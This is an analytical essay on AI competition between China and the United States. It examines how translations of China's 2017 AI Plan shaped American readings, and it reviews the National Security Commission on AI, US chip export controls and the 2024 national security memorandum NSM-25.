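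## Translating "commanding heights" and "world-leading"

Most of the Americans who argued about the 2017 Plan knew it only in English, and many quoted DigiChina's translation, which came out twelve days after the Plan. Specialists translated it carefully, but Chinese has no "a" or "the", rarely marks plurals and often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to decide things the drafters left open. In a passage about national rank, choosing "the" over "a" can turn one of several leaders into the only one.

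### The 2030 goal, word by word

Foreign writers often cite the Plan's goal for 2030. The State Council's Chinese text reads 到2030年人工智能理论、技术与应用总体达到世界领先水平，成为世界主要人工智能创新中心. A literal translation is roughly "by 2030 AI theory, technology and application overall reach world-leading level, become world main AI innovation center".

Flora Sapio and two colleagues produced a second full translation, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). A third version, China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2020), is a short summary on a website about Chinese law, but it keeps a word that both full translations omit.

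| Chinese | Literal sense | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs | China Justice Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能理论、技术与应用 | AI theory, technology and application | "China's AI theories, technologies, and applications" | "artificial intelligence theory, technology and application" | "the theory, technology and application of China's artificial intelligence" |
| 总体 | overall, on the whole | Left out | Left out | "generally" |
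| 达到世界领先水平 | reach world-leading level | "should achieve world-leading levels" | "achieve the world's leading level" | "will generally be world-leading" |
| 世界主要人工智能创新中心 | world main AI innovation center | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | Left out |

The English translation omits 总体, "overall". The Chinese text requires China to lead on balance, which allows it to trail in places, while the English requires it to lead in theory, in technology and in applications. If Chinese companies were ahead in robots and speech recognition in 2030 but American companies still designed better chips, an official in Beijing could cite 总体 and report that China had met the target. Someone who had read only the English would probably say it had failed.

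Chinese planners use 总体 ("overall") to indicate degree. In the three-year plan of 2016, the officials carrying out a State Council internet policy wanted AI to be level with the world overall and applications to be ahead in parts (局部领先). The three steps of the 2017 Plan go from level overall to ahead in some technologies to ahead overall. 总体 therefore means more than "some" but less than "all". The drafters used 全面 ("in every respect") repeatedly elsewhere in the Plan, but not here.

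"World-leading level" is also less exclusive than it sounds, because 水平 means a level, and several countries can be on the same one. In 2017 the drafters already called China's speech and image recognition 世界领先, world-leading. They wanted "a number of" world-leading companies by 2020 and a number of world-leading research and training bases by 2030. In an interview with Xinhua about the Plan, vice-minister Wang Zhigang compared China with 世界领先国家, which can mean "the world's leading country" or "the world's leading countries".

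Translators sometimes understate the Chinese instead. The Plan's 2030 target for the AI industry is 国际领先水平, an internationally leading level, but the Foundation for Law and International Affairs translates it as "international advanced level". "Advanced" (先进) is the standard the drafters set for 2020.

### One center among several, or the center

The second half of the goal is harder to translate because 主要 can mean either "main" or "major". The Plan's opening survey applies the word to several countries in the phrase 世界主要发达国家, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries". If 世界主要 were translated the same way in the 2030 goal, the result would be "a major AI innovation center of the world", and China could become one while Silicon Valley remained another.

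On the other hand, the drafters also wanted AI to be the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading by 2025, and there "the main driving force" is plainly the right translation. The grammar does not settle the question, but the promise of an overall lead just before slightly favors "the primary center". The drafters could have ruled out any equal by adding one character, 最, to make it "the most important", but they did not.

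China's own English-language outlets also differed on the translation. The government's summary used "a global innovation center". A day after the Plan's release, Wang (2017), in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, reported for the state broadcaster CGTN that China expected to be "the world's premier" one. *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an English article in the September issue of the Chinese trade magazine 中国经贸聚焦, also used "premier", so American translators did not invent the strong reading.

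Translating China's goal as becoming "a major center" or "the primary center" affects what kind of race the Plan describes. China and the United States can both be major centers, but only one country at a time can be the primary center.

### 制高点: high ground or Lenin's heights

制高点, literally "control-high-point", refers to high ground from which troops can control the land below. The same 制 appears in 制空权, command of the air. Both full translations of the 2017 Plan use "commanding heights", a phrase also associated with Lenin's economic policy. In the early 1920s his government let peasants and small traders back into the market but kept the "commanding heights" of heavy industry, banking and foreign trade under state control. A reader who remembers this may conclude that Beijing wants the state to own AI, or believes that whoever holds AI controls the rest of the economy.

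If 制高点 had Lenin's meaning, Chinese officials would probably use it when they discuss state ownership. In the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the State Council calls for concentrating state-owned capital in important industries, including those that affect the 国民经济命脉 (literally the "lifeblood" of the national economy). That phrase is much closer to Lenin's idea. The same passage also directs state capital into emerging industries, but the drafters did not call those industries 制高点.

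The 2017 Plan supports the Leninist reading even less. The term 制高点 appears twice, both times about technology, and the Plan's market principle gives companies the main role in choosing technical routes and setting product standards.

The military sense fits better, but only as a metaphor. The 2017 Plan also uses 主攻方向, "main direction of attack", and 第一方阵, which DigiChina translates as "first echelon" and the Foundation as "first phalanx". The 2026 outline calls for research universities to become the "main force" (主力军) of basic research and the "main position" (主阵地) for training talent. English speakers use military metaphors in a similar way when they speak of a war on cancer. The one section of the 2017 Plan that deals with the armed forces does not contain 制高点.

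"The commanding heights" also slightly overstates 制高点. 点 means "point", and the Chinese does not show whether the drafters meant one high point or all of them, whereas the usual English is definite and plural. In the 2030 goals, the drafters use 制高点 in the same sentence as a hope that China will have "important" influence on international AI research. It would be odd to add that hope if they thought the heights gave China control of the whole field.

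The phrase is also routine. In late 2025 Yin Hejun, the science minister, spoke of seizing the commanding heights of future science and technology in connection with quantum technology and biotechnology. The 2026 outline calls for China to seize the 制高点 of scientific and technological development in general. For cities, officials tend to use 高地 ("highland"), a plainer word that doesn't imply control. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) aims to make Chongqing a 高地 for innovative uses of AI. The State Council evidently expected more than one such highland, since in 2017 it encouraged local governments to build them.

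### "Seize the high ground" in the 15th Five-Year Plan

Chapter 13 of the State Council's outline of the new five-year plan calls for China to "seize the high ground in the industrial application of AI" (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). Reports that the plan calls for seizing the commanding heights of AI are nearly right, but they leave out "industrial application". The phrase comes from the Party's recommendations of October 2025, which are available in two good English versions.

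CSET's English translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), uses the phrase "seize the high ground in AI industrial applications". The CPC Central Committee's official English version, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), uses "strive to gain the edge in AI industrial application". For the similar phrase about science and technology, CSET again uses "seize the high ground", while the official version uses "achieve a leading position". State media kept to the official wording, as in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Why Should the “AI Plus” Initiative Be Fully Implemented?* (2025).

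CSET's translation manager thought that the official English glossed over much of the nuance, and that complaint is fair here. The 抢 in 抢占 means to grab or snatch, so the verb implies that somebody else wants the same high ground. "Gain the edge" drops the image of high ground and most of the sense of grabbing. The provinces and ministries that have to carry out the plan work from the Chinese. English readers can now check the Chinese more easily because the newsletter Sinocism has circulated an AI-translated bilingual text, *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

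Quoting "seize the commanding heights of AI" without the rest of the phrase is still misleading. In 2017 the commanding heights were AI science and technology. In 2026 they are the use of AI in industry, and the rest of the 2026 sentence is about spreading AI through science, culture, public services and government. A country with slightly worse models than its rival could take those heights if its factories and hospitals made better use of them.

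### 先发优势 and 主动权: starting first and acting first

Translators agree on 先发优势, which literally means "the advantage of setting out first". Both full English translations of the 2017 Plan render it as "first-mover advantage". Chinese economists often contrast it with 后发优势, the advantage a country gains by starting late and adopting what others have paid to invent.

The drafters also paired 先发优势 ("first-mover advantage") with an unusual verb, 构筑 ("construct"). A country that did not move first can still construct an advantage over many years, which may be how a government that was behind could promise to have one. In August 2026, the trade paper China Electronics News (2026) still described China as at the "chasing" stage in some of the technologies where others had started first.

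主动权 is harder to put into English. 主动 means acting of one's own accord, and its opposite, 被动, means having to react to someone else. 权 is a right or power. The usual translation, "the initiative", is a good one because the initiative in chess or war can also pass from one side to the other. Writers on Chinese AI policy often use 主动权, but it does not appear in the 2017 Plan. The drafters used 战略主动 for China and the stronger 主导权 for the developed countries. The Foundation's translators, like DigiChina's, translate both as "initiative".

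However, 主导 can be milder than "dominant". One of the Plan's four principles is 市场主导, which DigiChina translates as "Market-Dominant", although "market-led" would be more natural. The Plan also encourages Chinese AI companies to take part in setting international standards or to 主导 (lead) the process. So the Plan may be accusing other governments of wanting to run the competition, or only of wanting to lead it.

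Like 制高点, 主动权 is common in official prose. NUAA (2025), a university's booklet of Party reading, lists a *People's Daily* commentary on the general pattern of China's economy, with a headline about holding firmly to the 主动权 of development. The China Electronics News article on AI applications uses both terms and describes AI as helping China seize the 制高点 and win the 主动权 in global competition.

### 强国: strong at what?

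强国 means "strong country". Translators have rendered it as "power", "powerhouse" and "superpower", which do not mean the same thing to an American reader. CSET explains in a note that its translator uses "world power" for geopolitics in general and "powerhouse" for a single field. In either case, a 强国 ranks above a 大国, or "big country". China is already a manufacturing 大国 because it makes more goods than any other country, but it has to make better goods to become a manufacturing 强国.

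English translations of the same Chinese term can differ widely. In an interview in Chinese, Wang Zhigang told Xinhua that the 2017 Plan would speed up the building of a 世界科技强国. DigiChina's translation of the Plan renders this phrase as "global power in science and technology", while Xinhua's English report of Wang's remarks uses "a global leader in science and technology". By 2025 the Party's translators had chosen the blander "boost China's strength" in the field.

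Chinese leaders want China to be a 强国 in almost everything, so translating the word as "superpower" would misleadingly suggest a bid to rival the United States across the board. The 2026 outline uses it for manufacturing, product quality, space, transport, cyberspace, energy, education and talent. The Party's recommendations, reprinted by the State Council's statistics bureau, promise to make China a 体育强国, a country strong in sport. The 2017 Plan applies the word to science and technology, the economy and manufacturing, but never to AI itself.

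### The English wording in Washington

On November 1, 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, described the Plan at a conference in Washington. He said that the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be better than the Americans by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that the Chinese government had said so. The 2020 claim is a fair summary. The 2025 claim omits that the goal for that year covers only some technologies and applications. The 2030 claim replaces a world-leading level with "dominate", a verb that the State Council had not used of China.

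Schmidt later chaired the Commission. In the 2021 final report, the commissioners treated as serious a Chinese goal of taking America's place as the leading country in AI within ten years. The Plan does not name the United States, though it was the obvious country to overtake. The 2017 article in 中国经贸聚焦 had drawn the same conclusion more cautiously, with China "potentially surpassing the United States". The Commission's sentence describes a single position that China would take from another country, rather than a level that China would reach, as in the Chinese goal.

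The Congressional Research Service stayed closer to the translation. In a report to Congress on AI and national security, its analysts quoted "firmly seize the strategic initiative" and "world leading levels" from DigiChina's English version. But they applied the second phrase to AI investment, whereas the Plan set it as a goal for theory, technology and applications.

Senior US officials used "commanding heights" in Lenin's sense in speeches. In October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence accused Beijing of taking American intellectual property to win "the commanding heights of the 21st century economy". In July 2020 Attorney General William Barr said China was trying to seize the commanding heights of the global economy. Both were talking about Chinese industrial policy in general, and the phrase was familiar in English long before 2017, so they may not have got it from a translation of the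 AI plan. But their audiences would naturally have understood the AI plan's "commanding heights" in the same way.

The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in a database of national policies, also uses "primary". *China's AI Ambitions*, by the European Chamber, a business lobby in China, describes the 2030 target as becoming "the dominant global player". Creemers and colleagues, who translated the Plan, were more cautious and put "Lead" in quotation marks in the title of their analysis.

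### Whether the ambition depends on the translation

An American official might reply that this is quibbling, because even in the softest translation China plans to be at a world-leading level in AI overall by 2030 and to be a major center of innovation. In *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard*, published in the state-run *China Daily*, Ma (2017) wrote that the country "scrambles to lead the world" and gave the planned size of the industry in 2030 as 1 trillion yuan, about $148 billion. Those numbers and dates do not depend on how the slogans are translated. Repetition by officials does not make a phrase insincere either, and a government that says it wants to lead in AI, quantum technology and space may want to lead in all of them.

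This reply is right about the ambition, and specialists in Chinese policy reach the same view without relying on any one phrase. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* treats the 2026 plan as an ambitious roadmap toward growth and "geopolitical leverage", and as a warning to the United States and the European Union. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology", though she is not sure the bet will pay off.

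Even "the dominant global player", the most inflated of the English translations, describes only a position in the AI industry, not an end to the contest with the United States. The German Marshall Fund's first point about the 2026 plan is that Beijing prioritizes spreading AI through the economy rather than focusing only on the most advanced models.

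## Winning: the US National Security Commission on AI, 2019–2021

On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", the first presidential order devoted to AI. Trump said that the United States already led the world in AI research and deployment, and that continued leadership was "of paramount importance" to its economic and national security. He told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, share more data and computing power with researchers, train workers and help write technical standards. He also wanted to keep critical AI technologies away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", though he did not name China.

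The order came with no new money, and Trump did not describe what the country would lose if it came second. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress had created six months earlier, addressed both matters. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the summary of chapter 9 of their final report, the commissioners complained that the government championed AI leadership "in speeches and memorandums" while putting few resources behind it. They wrote about leadership too, but they kept returning to the word "win".

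### The commissioners and their employers

According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, Congress told the Commission to study research funding, the workforce, military risks, ethics and ways to sustain American technological advantage, among other subjects. The commissioners therefore started from the assumption that this advantage was worth keeping, and nobody had asked them to assess its value.

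The Commission settled on its vocabulary early. It began work in the spring of 2019, and Gizmodo reported that in November Schmidt told a conference on its first interim report that "we have to win". In March 2020, a year before the final report, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described the Commission's purpose as speeding up American efforts to "win the AI competition".

Schmidt, the chairman, had been chief executive of Google. The vice chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense. The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud business; and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to take over the whole company. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the Commission recommended that the government pay for much more of it.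 In December 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with the same four. The contracts show how much business was at stake, but they do not prove that the members' advice was self-serving, because the Pentagon had been trying to buy such services since before the Commission existed.

According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Those chapters deal with the Pentagon's digital foundations and with AI innovation. Schmidt's investments later drew criticism. In October 2022, CNBC reported that he had invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman, though it found no sign that he had broken any rules.

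The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also sued the Commission for its records. A federal court ruled in December 2019 that the Commission had to answer freedom of information requests, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings. In the preface, the commissioners present transparency as one of their two guiding principles and mention five public plenary sessions, but not the lawsuit.

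The conflicts of interest are a good reason to distrust the Commission's recommended figures for government spending on AI. They matter less for its account of the rivalry with China, which outsiders could check. MacroPolo (2021), which did not sell cloud computing, called the report "comprehensive, clear-eyed, and authoritative". The commissioners also included some material likely to displease the big companies, such as a warning that consolidation in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness.

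### The case for spending and reorganizing

The final report runs to more than 750 pages, but its main argument has only three premises and a conclusion.

The first premise is that AI speeds up innovation in every field. In the executive summary of its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) reasons that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. The commissioners had offered some evidence in October 2020. An AI program had beaten an experienced fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight, another had helped shoot down a cruise missile in a test, and a text generator had written paragraphs that could pass for a person's. These demonstrations are impressive, but they come from a handful of fields, so the claim about every field was an extrapolation.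 The commissioners also knew that putting AI to use is harder than demonstrating it. In January 2021, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) described trying to employ AI as "a slog even after the science is settled".

The second premise is that China is a committed competitor of roughly equal standing. The commissioners called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, but acknowledged that the main indexes generally put the United States ahead. They gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation within a decade. In the executive summary, they made this fairly cautious forecast conditional on current trends continuing.

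The Commission was less cautious about Chinese intentions. According to the summary of chapter 9, China's AI plans reflect a belief in Beijing that AI will "fundamentally reshape military and economic competition". This is a defensible reading of the 2017 Plan, although the State Council wrote far more about the economy than about the armed forces.

The third premise is that the American government is not organized to win. Federal spending on research and development had fallen from a peak above 2 percent of GDP to 0.7 percent in 2018. The government talked about a global competition for talent while tightening visas for skilled workers. Several White House councils each handled part of technology policy, but none was in charge of all of it. MacroPolo counted nearly 700 uses of "China" or "Chinese" in the report, but concluded from the recommendations that the United States' chief opponent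 was itself.

The commissioners concluded that the government should spend far more and reorganize itself. They wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the Vice President, and they wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected the total to eventually reach hundreds of billions. They compared this with the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

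The three premises do not quite support the conclusion. China might be about to overtake the United States in an important technology without this being a national emergency, and the commissioners partly conceded this. After listing China's papers, start-ups and networks, they wrote that none of it would concern them "from a national security perspective" if China were not an authoritarian one-party state that threatened American interests. By this reasoning, the importance of a lead depends on which country holds it. If Canada overtook the United States in AI, American companies would lose business, but Washington would have no grounds for alarm.

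### Where the "much larger game" comes from

The Commission made its boldest statement about the value of a lead in its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020). In the co-chairs' letter, Schmidt and Work wrote that whoever wins the AI competition "will be positioned to win a much larger game", and presented this as the "one big idea" the Commission wanted to convey. The line does not appear in their letter in the final report or in that report's executive summary.

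The reason the commissioners gave in 2020 was that the whole innovation base behind the economy and national security would come to rely on AI. They used the line again in the January 2021 draft, this time about online platforms such as search engines and social media, and described how a lead could grow. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts still more users, until a few companies dominate. If those companies were Chinese, Beijing could harvest data from people abroad and would have more power to coerce other countries and spread propaganda.

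This mechanism is real, and economists had long used it to explain why one search engine tends to beat the others. But it gives the winner a strong market position and some political leverage, far less than it would take to settle a contest between two nuclear powers. Even in the original line, the winners would only be "positioned" to win the larger game.

The wording became stronger in one place. The draft's introduction ends with a claim that whoever turns AI into applications first "will have the advantage". In the matching paragraph of the final executive summary, the commissioners wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". That is closer to the idea of a self-reinforcing lead, but they did not say that the gap would become impossible to close.

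### What winning would settle

In the draft, the commissioners expected a lead in AI to advance "all dimensions of national power", including health care and food production. Chapter 9 calls AI "a new pillar of strategic competition" that also heightens competition in the existing pillars. That makes AI one pillar among several, though one that affects all the others. Of the four claims about AI and power, this view best fits the claim that AI underlies most other advantages.

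The commissioners did not expect the race to end, and the phrase "win the AI era" is hard to take literally, because nobody can say when an era has been won. They wrote that the race for AI supremacy was unlike the race to the Moon, and they wanted a technology strategy aimed at "long-term" leadership. They also wanted to "win" the global competition for talent, which a country has to do again with every class of graduates. Schmidt and Work described 2021 as "the beginning of the beginning".

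It is less clear whether a lead would last. First-mover advantages favor the leader, but the Commission's main warning was that China could erase an American technological lead dating from the Second World War, and Schmidt and Work described AI as often open-source and "diffusing rapidly". According to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), Schmidt told reporters that hardware exports are much easier to control than algorithms, which inevitably spread across borders. This is one reason the Commission also set a target for staying ahead of China in chips.

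Near the end of the executive summary, the commissioners wrote, "Leadership in AI is necessary but not sufficient for overall U.S. technological leadership." By this reasoning, a country that loses its lead in AI cannot preserve its overall technological leadership with better biotechnology or batteries, and a country that wins in AI can still fall behind overall. The commissioners therefore listed seven other technologies in which the United States had to lead, among them quantum computing, robotics and energy storage. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report as the first step toward a national strategy for technology in general.

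The Commission was much surer that losing would be a disaster than that winning would bring victory. These views are consistent, since a country could need AI to avoid defeat and still not win by leading in it. They are also enough to justify a large budget, which may be why the commissioners never had to explain how an AI lead would defeat China.

The economic passages support this reading. According to chapter 9, the country with "the most resilient and productive economic base" will be best placed to take over world leadership. AI helps build such a base, but so do schools, factories and allies, so a country with slightly worse AI could in principle have the stronger economy.

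The commissioners wanted to keep working with China while competing to beat it. They wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". They proposed "targeted disentanglement" instead, meaning that the two countries would separate only in key sectors. Klein's article in the *South China Morning Post* opened with this refusal to decouple completely. The commissioners also proposed regular talks with China on science and technology, covering problems such as climate change. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) kept these talks separate from a second set, on AI weapons and nuclear stability, so that disputes in the wider relationship would not disrupt them.

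The commissioners' decision to keep ties with China suggests that they expected a long rivalry, even if their reasons were mainly selfish. Chinese researchers and customers were helping American laboratories and companies, so cutting ties would have hurt Americans. The State Council had similar reasons for favoring openness in 2017. But if the commissioners had believed that a lead would settle everything, the harm to Americans would have looked trivial, and they would have had a strong reason to cut China off at once.

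AGI could have changed this calculation, but the commissioners gave it little attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the NSCAI report's introduction to the technology, lists "more general" AI last among five research frontiers, after human-machine teaming, new ways of learning, edge computing (running AI on local devices) and better reasoning. It also notes that AI systems so far had "narrow and deep competencies", fundamentally different from human abilities. Some of the Commission's staff were more interested. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) recalled in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many of their team had followed the subject since their early days at the Commission. But none of the three premises depends on AGI. In the draft, the commissioners expected many of the most important effects to come from existing algorithms, some more than a decade old.

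The Commission's answer to the question of reach was strong, its answer on the end of the race was weak, and its answers on permanence and other strengths were mixed. It regarded AI as the most important technology in a contest that would continue no matter who was ahead.

### What the government adopted

CNAS (2021) expected the recommendations to shape American AI strategy for years, particularly at the Pentagon. The record by the time Biden left office was mixed:

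| Recommendation | Outcome by January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Have the head of the Pentagon's AI center report to the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary | Congress put the center under the Deputy Secretary in the defense act for fiscal year 2021 |
| Pilot a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers | The same act set up a task force; the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 |
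| Spend about $35 billion on domestic chip manufacturing | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion |
| Affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same from China and Russia | The United States did so in 2022; Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024; Russia made no matching commitment |
| Create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House | Not adopted |
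| Found a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government | Not adopted |
| Give a green card to everyone who earns a doctorate in AI at an accredited US university | Not adopted |
| Raise nonmilitary federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending remained far below this |

The Commission was only partly responsible for the successes. Members of Congress had introduced the first version of the chip subsidies in June 2020, and a shortage of chips for cars did at least as much as any report to get them passed. The export controls that began in 2022 went in a direction the commissioners had recommended, but others had recommended it too.

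Congress and the White House were willing to subsidize factories and rearrange offices at the Pentagon. But they would not give one White House council authority over technology policy or change immigration law, even though Schmidt and Work had called the shortage of skilled people the government's "most conspicuous" AI deficit.

The Commission's ideas also had advocates after it closed in October 2021. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. AI Today (2025) traces the idea for the project to Henry Kissinger, who had run a similar one for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the 1950s. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, endorsed the Commission's figure of $32 billion a year, but Congress did not appropriate the money.

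## Keeping an edge: export controls and the 2024 memorandum

In 2021 the Commission advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a conference of the Commission's private successor that such a margin was too small. He said American export policy had used a "sliding scale" that required the country to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

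A generation of chips is one round of manufacturing technology and usually lasts two or three years. Under a sliding scale, Washington could let Chinese customers move up a generation whenever American and allied companies did, which kept the gap about the same. Sullivan's new standard sets no upper limit on the lead the United States should seek.

Sullivan did not explain what a larger lead would achieve. The sentence was about "advanced logic and memory chips", which go into phones, cars and missiles as well as AI data centers. Sullivan called leadership in three families of technology a national security imperative: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. AI was only one item in the list of computing technologies. An official who thought that AI alone would decide the contest with China would hardly have put clean energy beside it. But Sullivan gave the speech about ten weeks before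 OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what the administration believed later.

### Fixed limits and a moving frontier

Three weeks after the speech, on October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began to require licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China, along with the equipment to make them. Most applications to sell the chips would face a "presumption of denial", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). (The Bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.)

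The Bureau set the limits in absolute terms, so they did not rise when American companies improved their products. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, a Chinese company that could buy chips half as fast as the best in 2022 would be limited to chips an eighth as fast as the best by 2026. The limits on factory equipment applied to the production of logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers and below. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had been making 14-nanometer chips since 2019, so the Bureau was trying to hold China at or below a level it had already reached.

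Companies soon found ways around the limits. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips that stayed just within them. In October 2023 the Bureau stopped testing connection speed and relied on processing power, which brought those versions under the controls. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

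On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to most of the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited a 2018 law in which Congress declared, without specifying a margin, that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing.

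The diffusion rule put no limits on chip sales to 18 close allies. In most other countries, buyers without special approval could together acquire up to 50,000 advanced chips per country. The Bureau also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone with a copy run it. According to the White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aims included "keeping frontier training at home" and making sure that the world's AI "runs on American rails". So the administration wanted the best models to come from the United States. It also wanted everyone else to depend on American technology, which is mostly an aim about market share.

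A senior White House official told reporters that American models were "six to 18 months ahead" of Chinese ones, "and so every minute counts", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks* (2025). Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* attributes the estimate to Sullivan. In 2022 Sullivan had rejected a lead of a couple of generations in chips, or roughly five years, as too small. Models and chips are different things, but after more than two years of controls, the estimated lead in models was at most a year and a half.

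Nvidia replied that the rule "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage". The company had sales to protect, but like the government, it assumed that the United States should keep its lead. They disagreed about whether selling fewer chips would help. The diffusion rule never took full effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the Bureau later told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

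### The three objectives of NSM-25

NSM-25, Biden's memorandum of October 2024, has a section on objectives, in which the White House set three for the government:

- to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI";
- to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards;
- to keep building a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally.

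Only the first objective is about being ahead of other countries, and the drafters attached conditions to it. A country that built the world's most powerful AI but could not make it safe would not meet the objective.

The orders that follow are mostly practical. Agencies were to speed up visas for AI specialists, help data centers get permits and electricity, and protect AI companies from foreign spies. The AI Safety Institute, an office of the Commerce Department, was to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. After two years of defending the country's lead in AI, the White House also ordered an economic assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage and the risks to it, due in 180 days.

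Section 3 of the 2024 memorandum says that leadership in responsible AI development benefits national security by enabling useful applications, "unlocking economic growth, and avoiding strategic surprise". These benefits are large, but the United States could gain all of them without eliminating a rival. The last is purely defensive, since avoiding surprise only prevents a bad outcome.

The 2024 memorandum warns that the United States risks "losing ground to strategic competitors" if the government fails to use AI for national security with "responsible speed" and to keep American AI safe. On this view, a country with the best laboratories could still fall behind because its armed forces and spy agencies were slow to adopt what the laboratories produced. The memorandum adds that giving up the technological edge would "greatly harm" national security, undermine foreign policy and erode human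 rights and democratic norms around the world, but it does not describe this setback as final.

NSM-25 is also cautious about the future of the technology. It says, "Predicting technological change with certainty is impossible," although the forces behind recent progress show "little sign of abating". It lists better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger collections of training data, and concludes that AI "may continue" to become more powerful and general. The usual argument for a decisive lead needs a much firmer forecast. NSM-25 comes closest to the idea of AI that does AI research in its instructions for safety tests, which call for checking whether a model could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. It treats this as a hazard and does not suggest that it could help the United States win.

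According to the memorandum, American success in the age of AI will be measured "not only by the preeminence" of the country's technology but also by its leadership in developing effective global norms and its work in international institutions. But good norms can also serve preeminence. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, the speech that launched the memorandum, Sullivan (2024) argued that the United States could not lead the world if people did not trust its AI systems.

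### "Decisive edge" and the four questions

NSM-25 does use the word "decisive", in a passage about past technologies. The White House wrote that American national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System (GPS) and nuclear propulsion "to gain a decisive edge".

None of these technologies ended a rivalry. The first American nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and the Soviet Union had its own by 1958. Russia and China later built their own satellite navigation systems. The drafters evidently used "decisive" much as soldiers do, to mean a marked advantage that may not last. They did not apply the phrase to AI, but Trump did in NSPM-11, which replaced the memorandum in 2026.

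Of the four questions, NSM-25 gives its strongest answer on how far a lead reaches. It says AI "is likely to affect almost all domains with national security significance" and predicts economic benefits as well. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), an official said frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". This claim covers nearly the whole contest, though it does not go as far as saying that AI will decide the outcome.

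The 2024 memorandum set no end point for the race. It placed AI in a series of "eras of technological transition" that had already produced submarines, aircraft, space systems and cyber tools, and gave no reason to think AI would be the last. It required agencies to report on their progress every year for at least five years.

NSM-25 does not treat a lead in AI as permanent, and so does not treat it as decisive. It states that the United States "has benefited from a head start", but that competitors are working hard to catch up and may soon spend more on research than American developers can match without the government's help. The government therefore cannot take the strength of the American AI industry "for granted".

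The memorandum said less about whether other strengths could make up for losing the lead in AI. It said that America's network of allies "confers significant advantages over competitors", which suggests that AI is not the only strength that counts. But that sentence introduced a plan to develop AI jointly with those allies. The memorandum presented the alliances mainly as a way to help the United States stay ahead in AI, and did not consider how far they would help if it fell behind.

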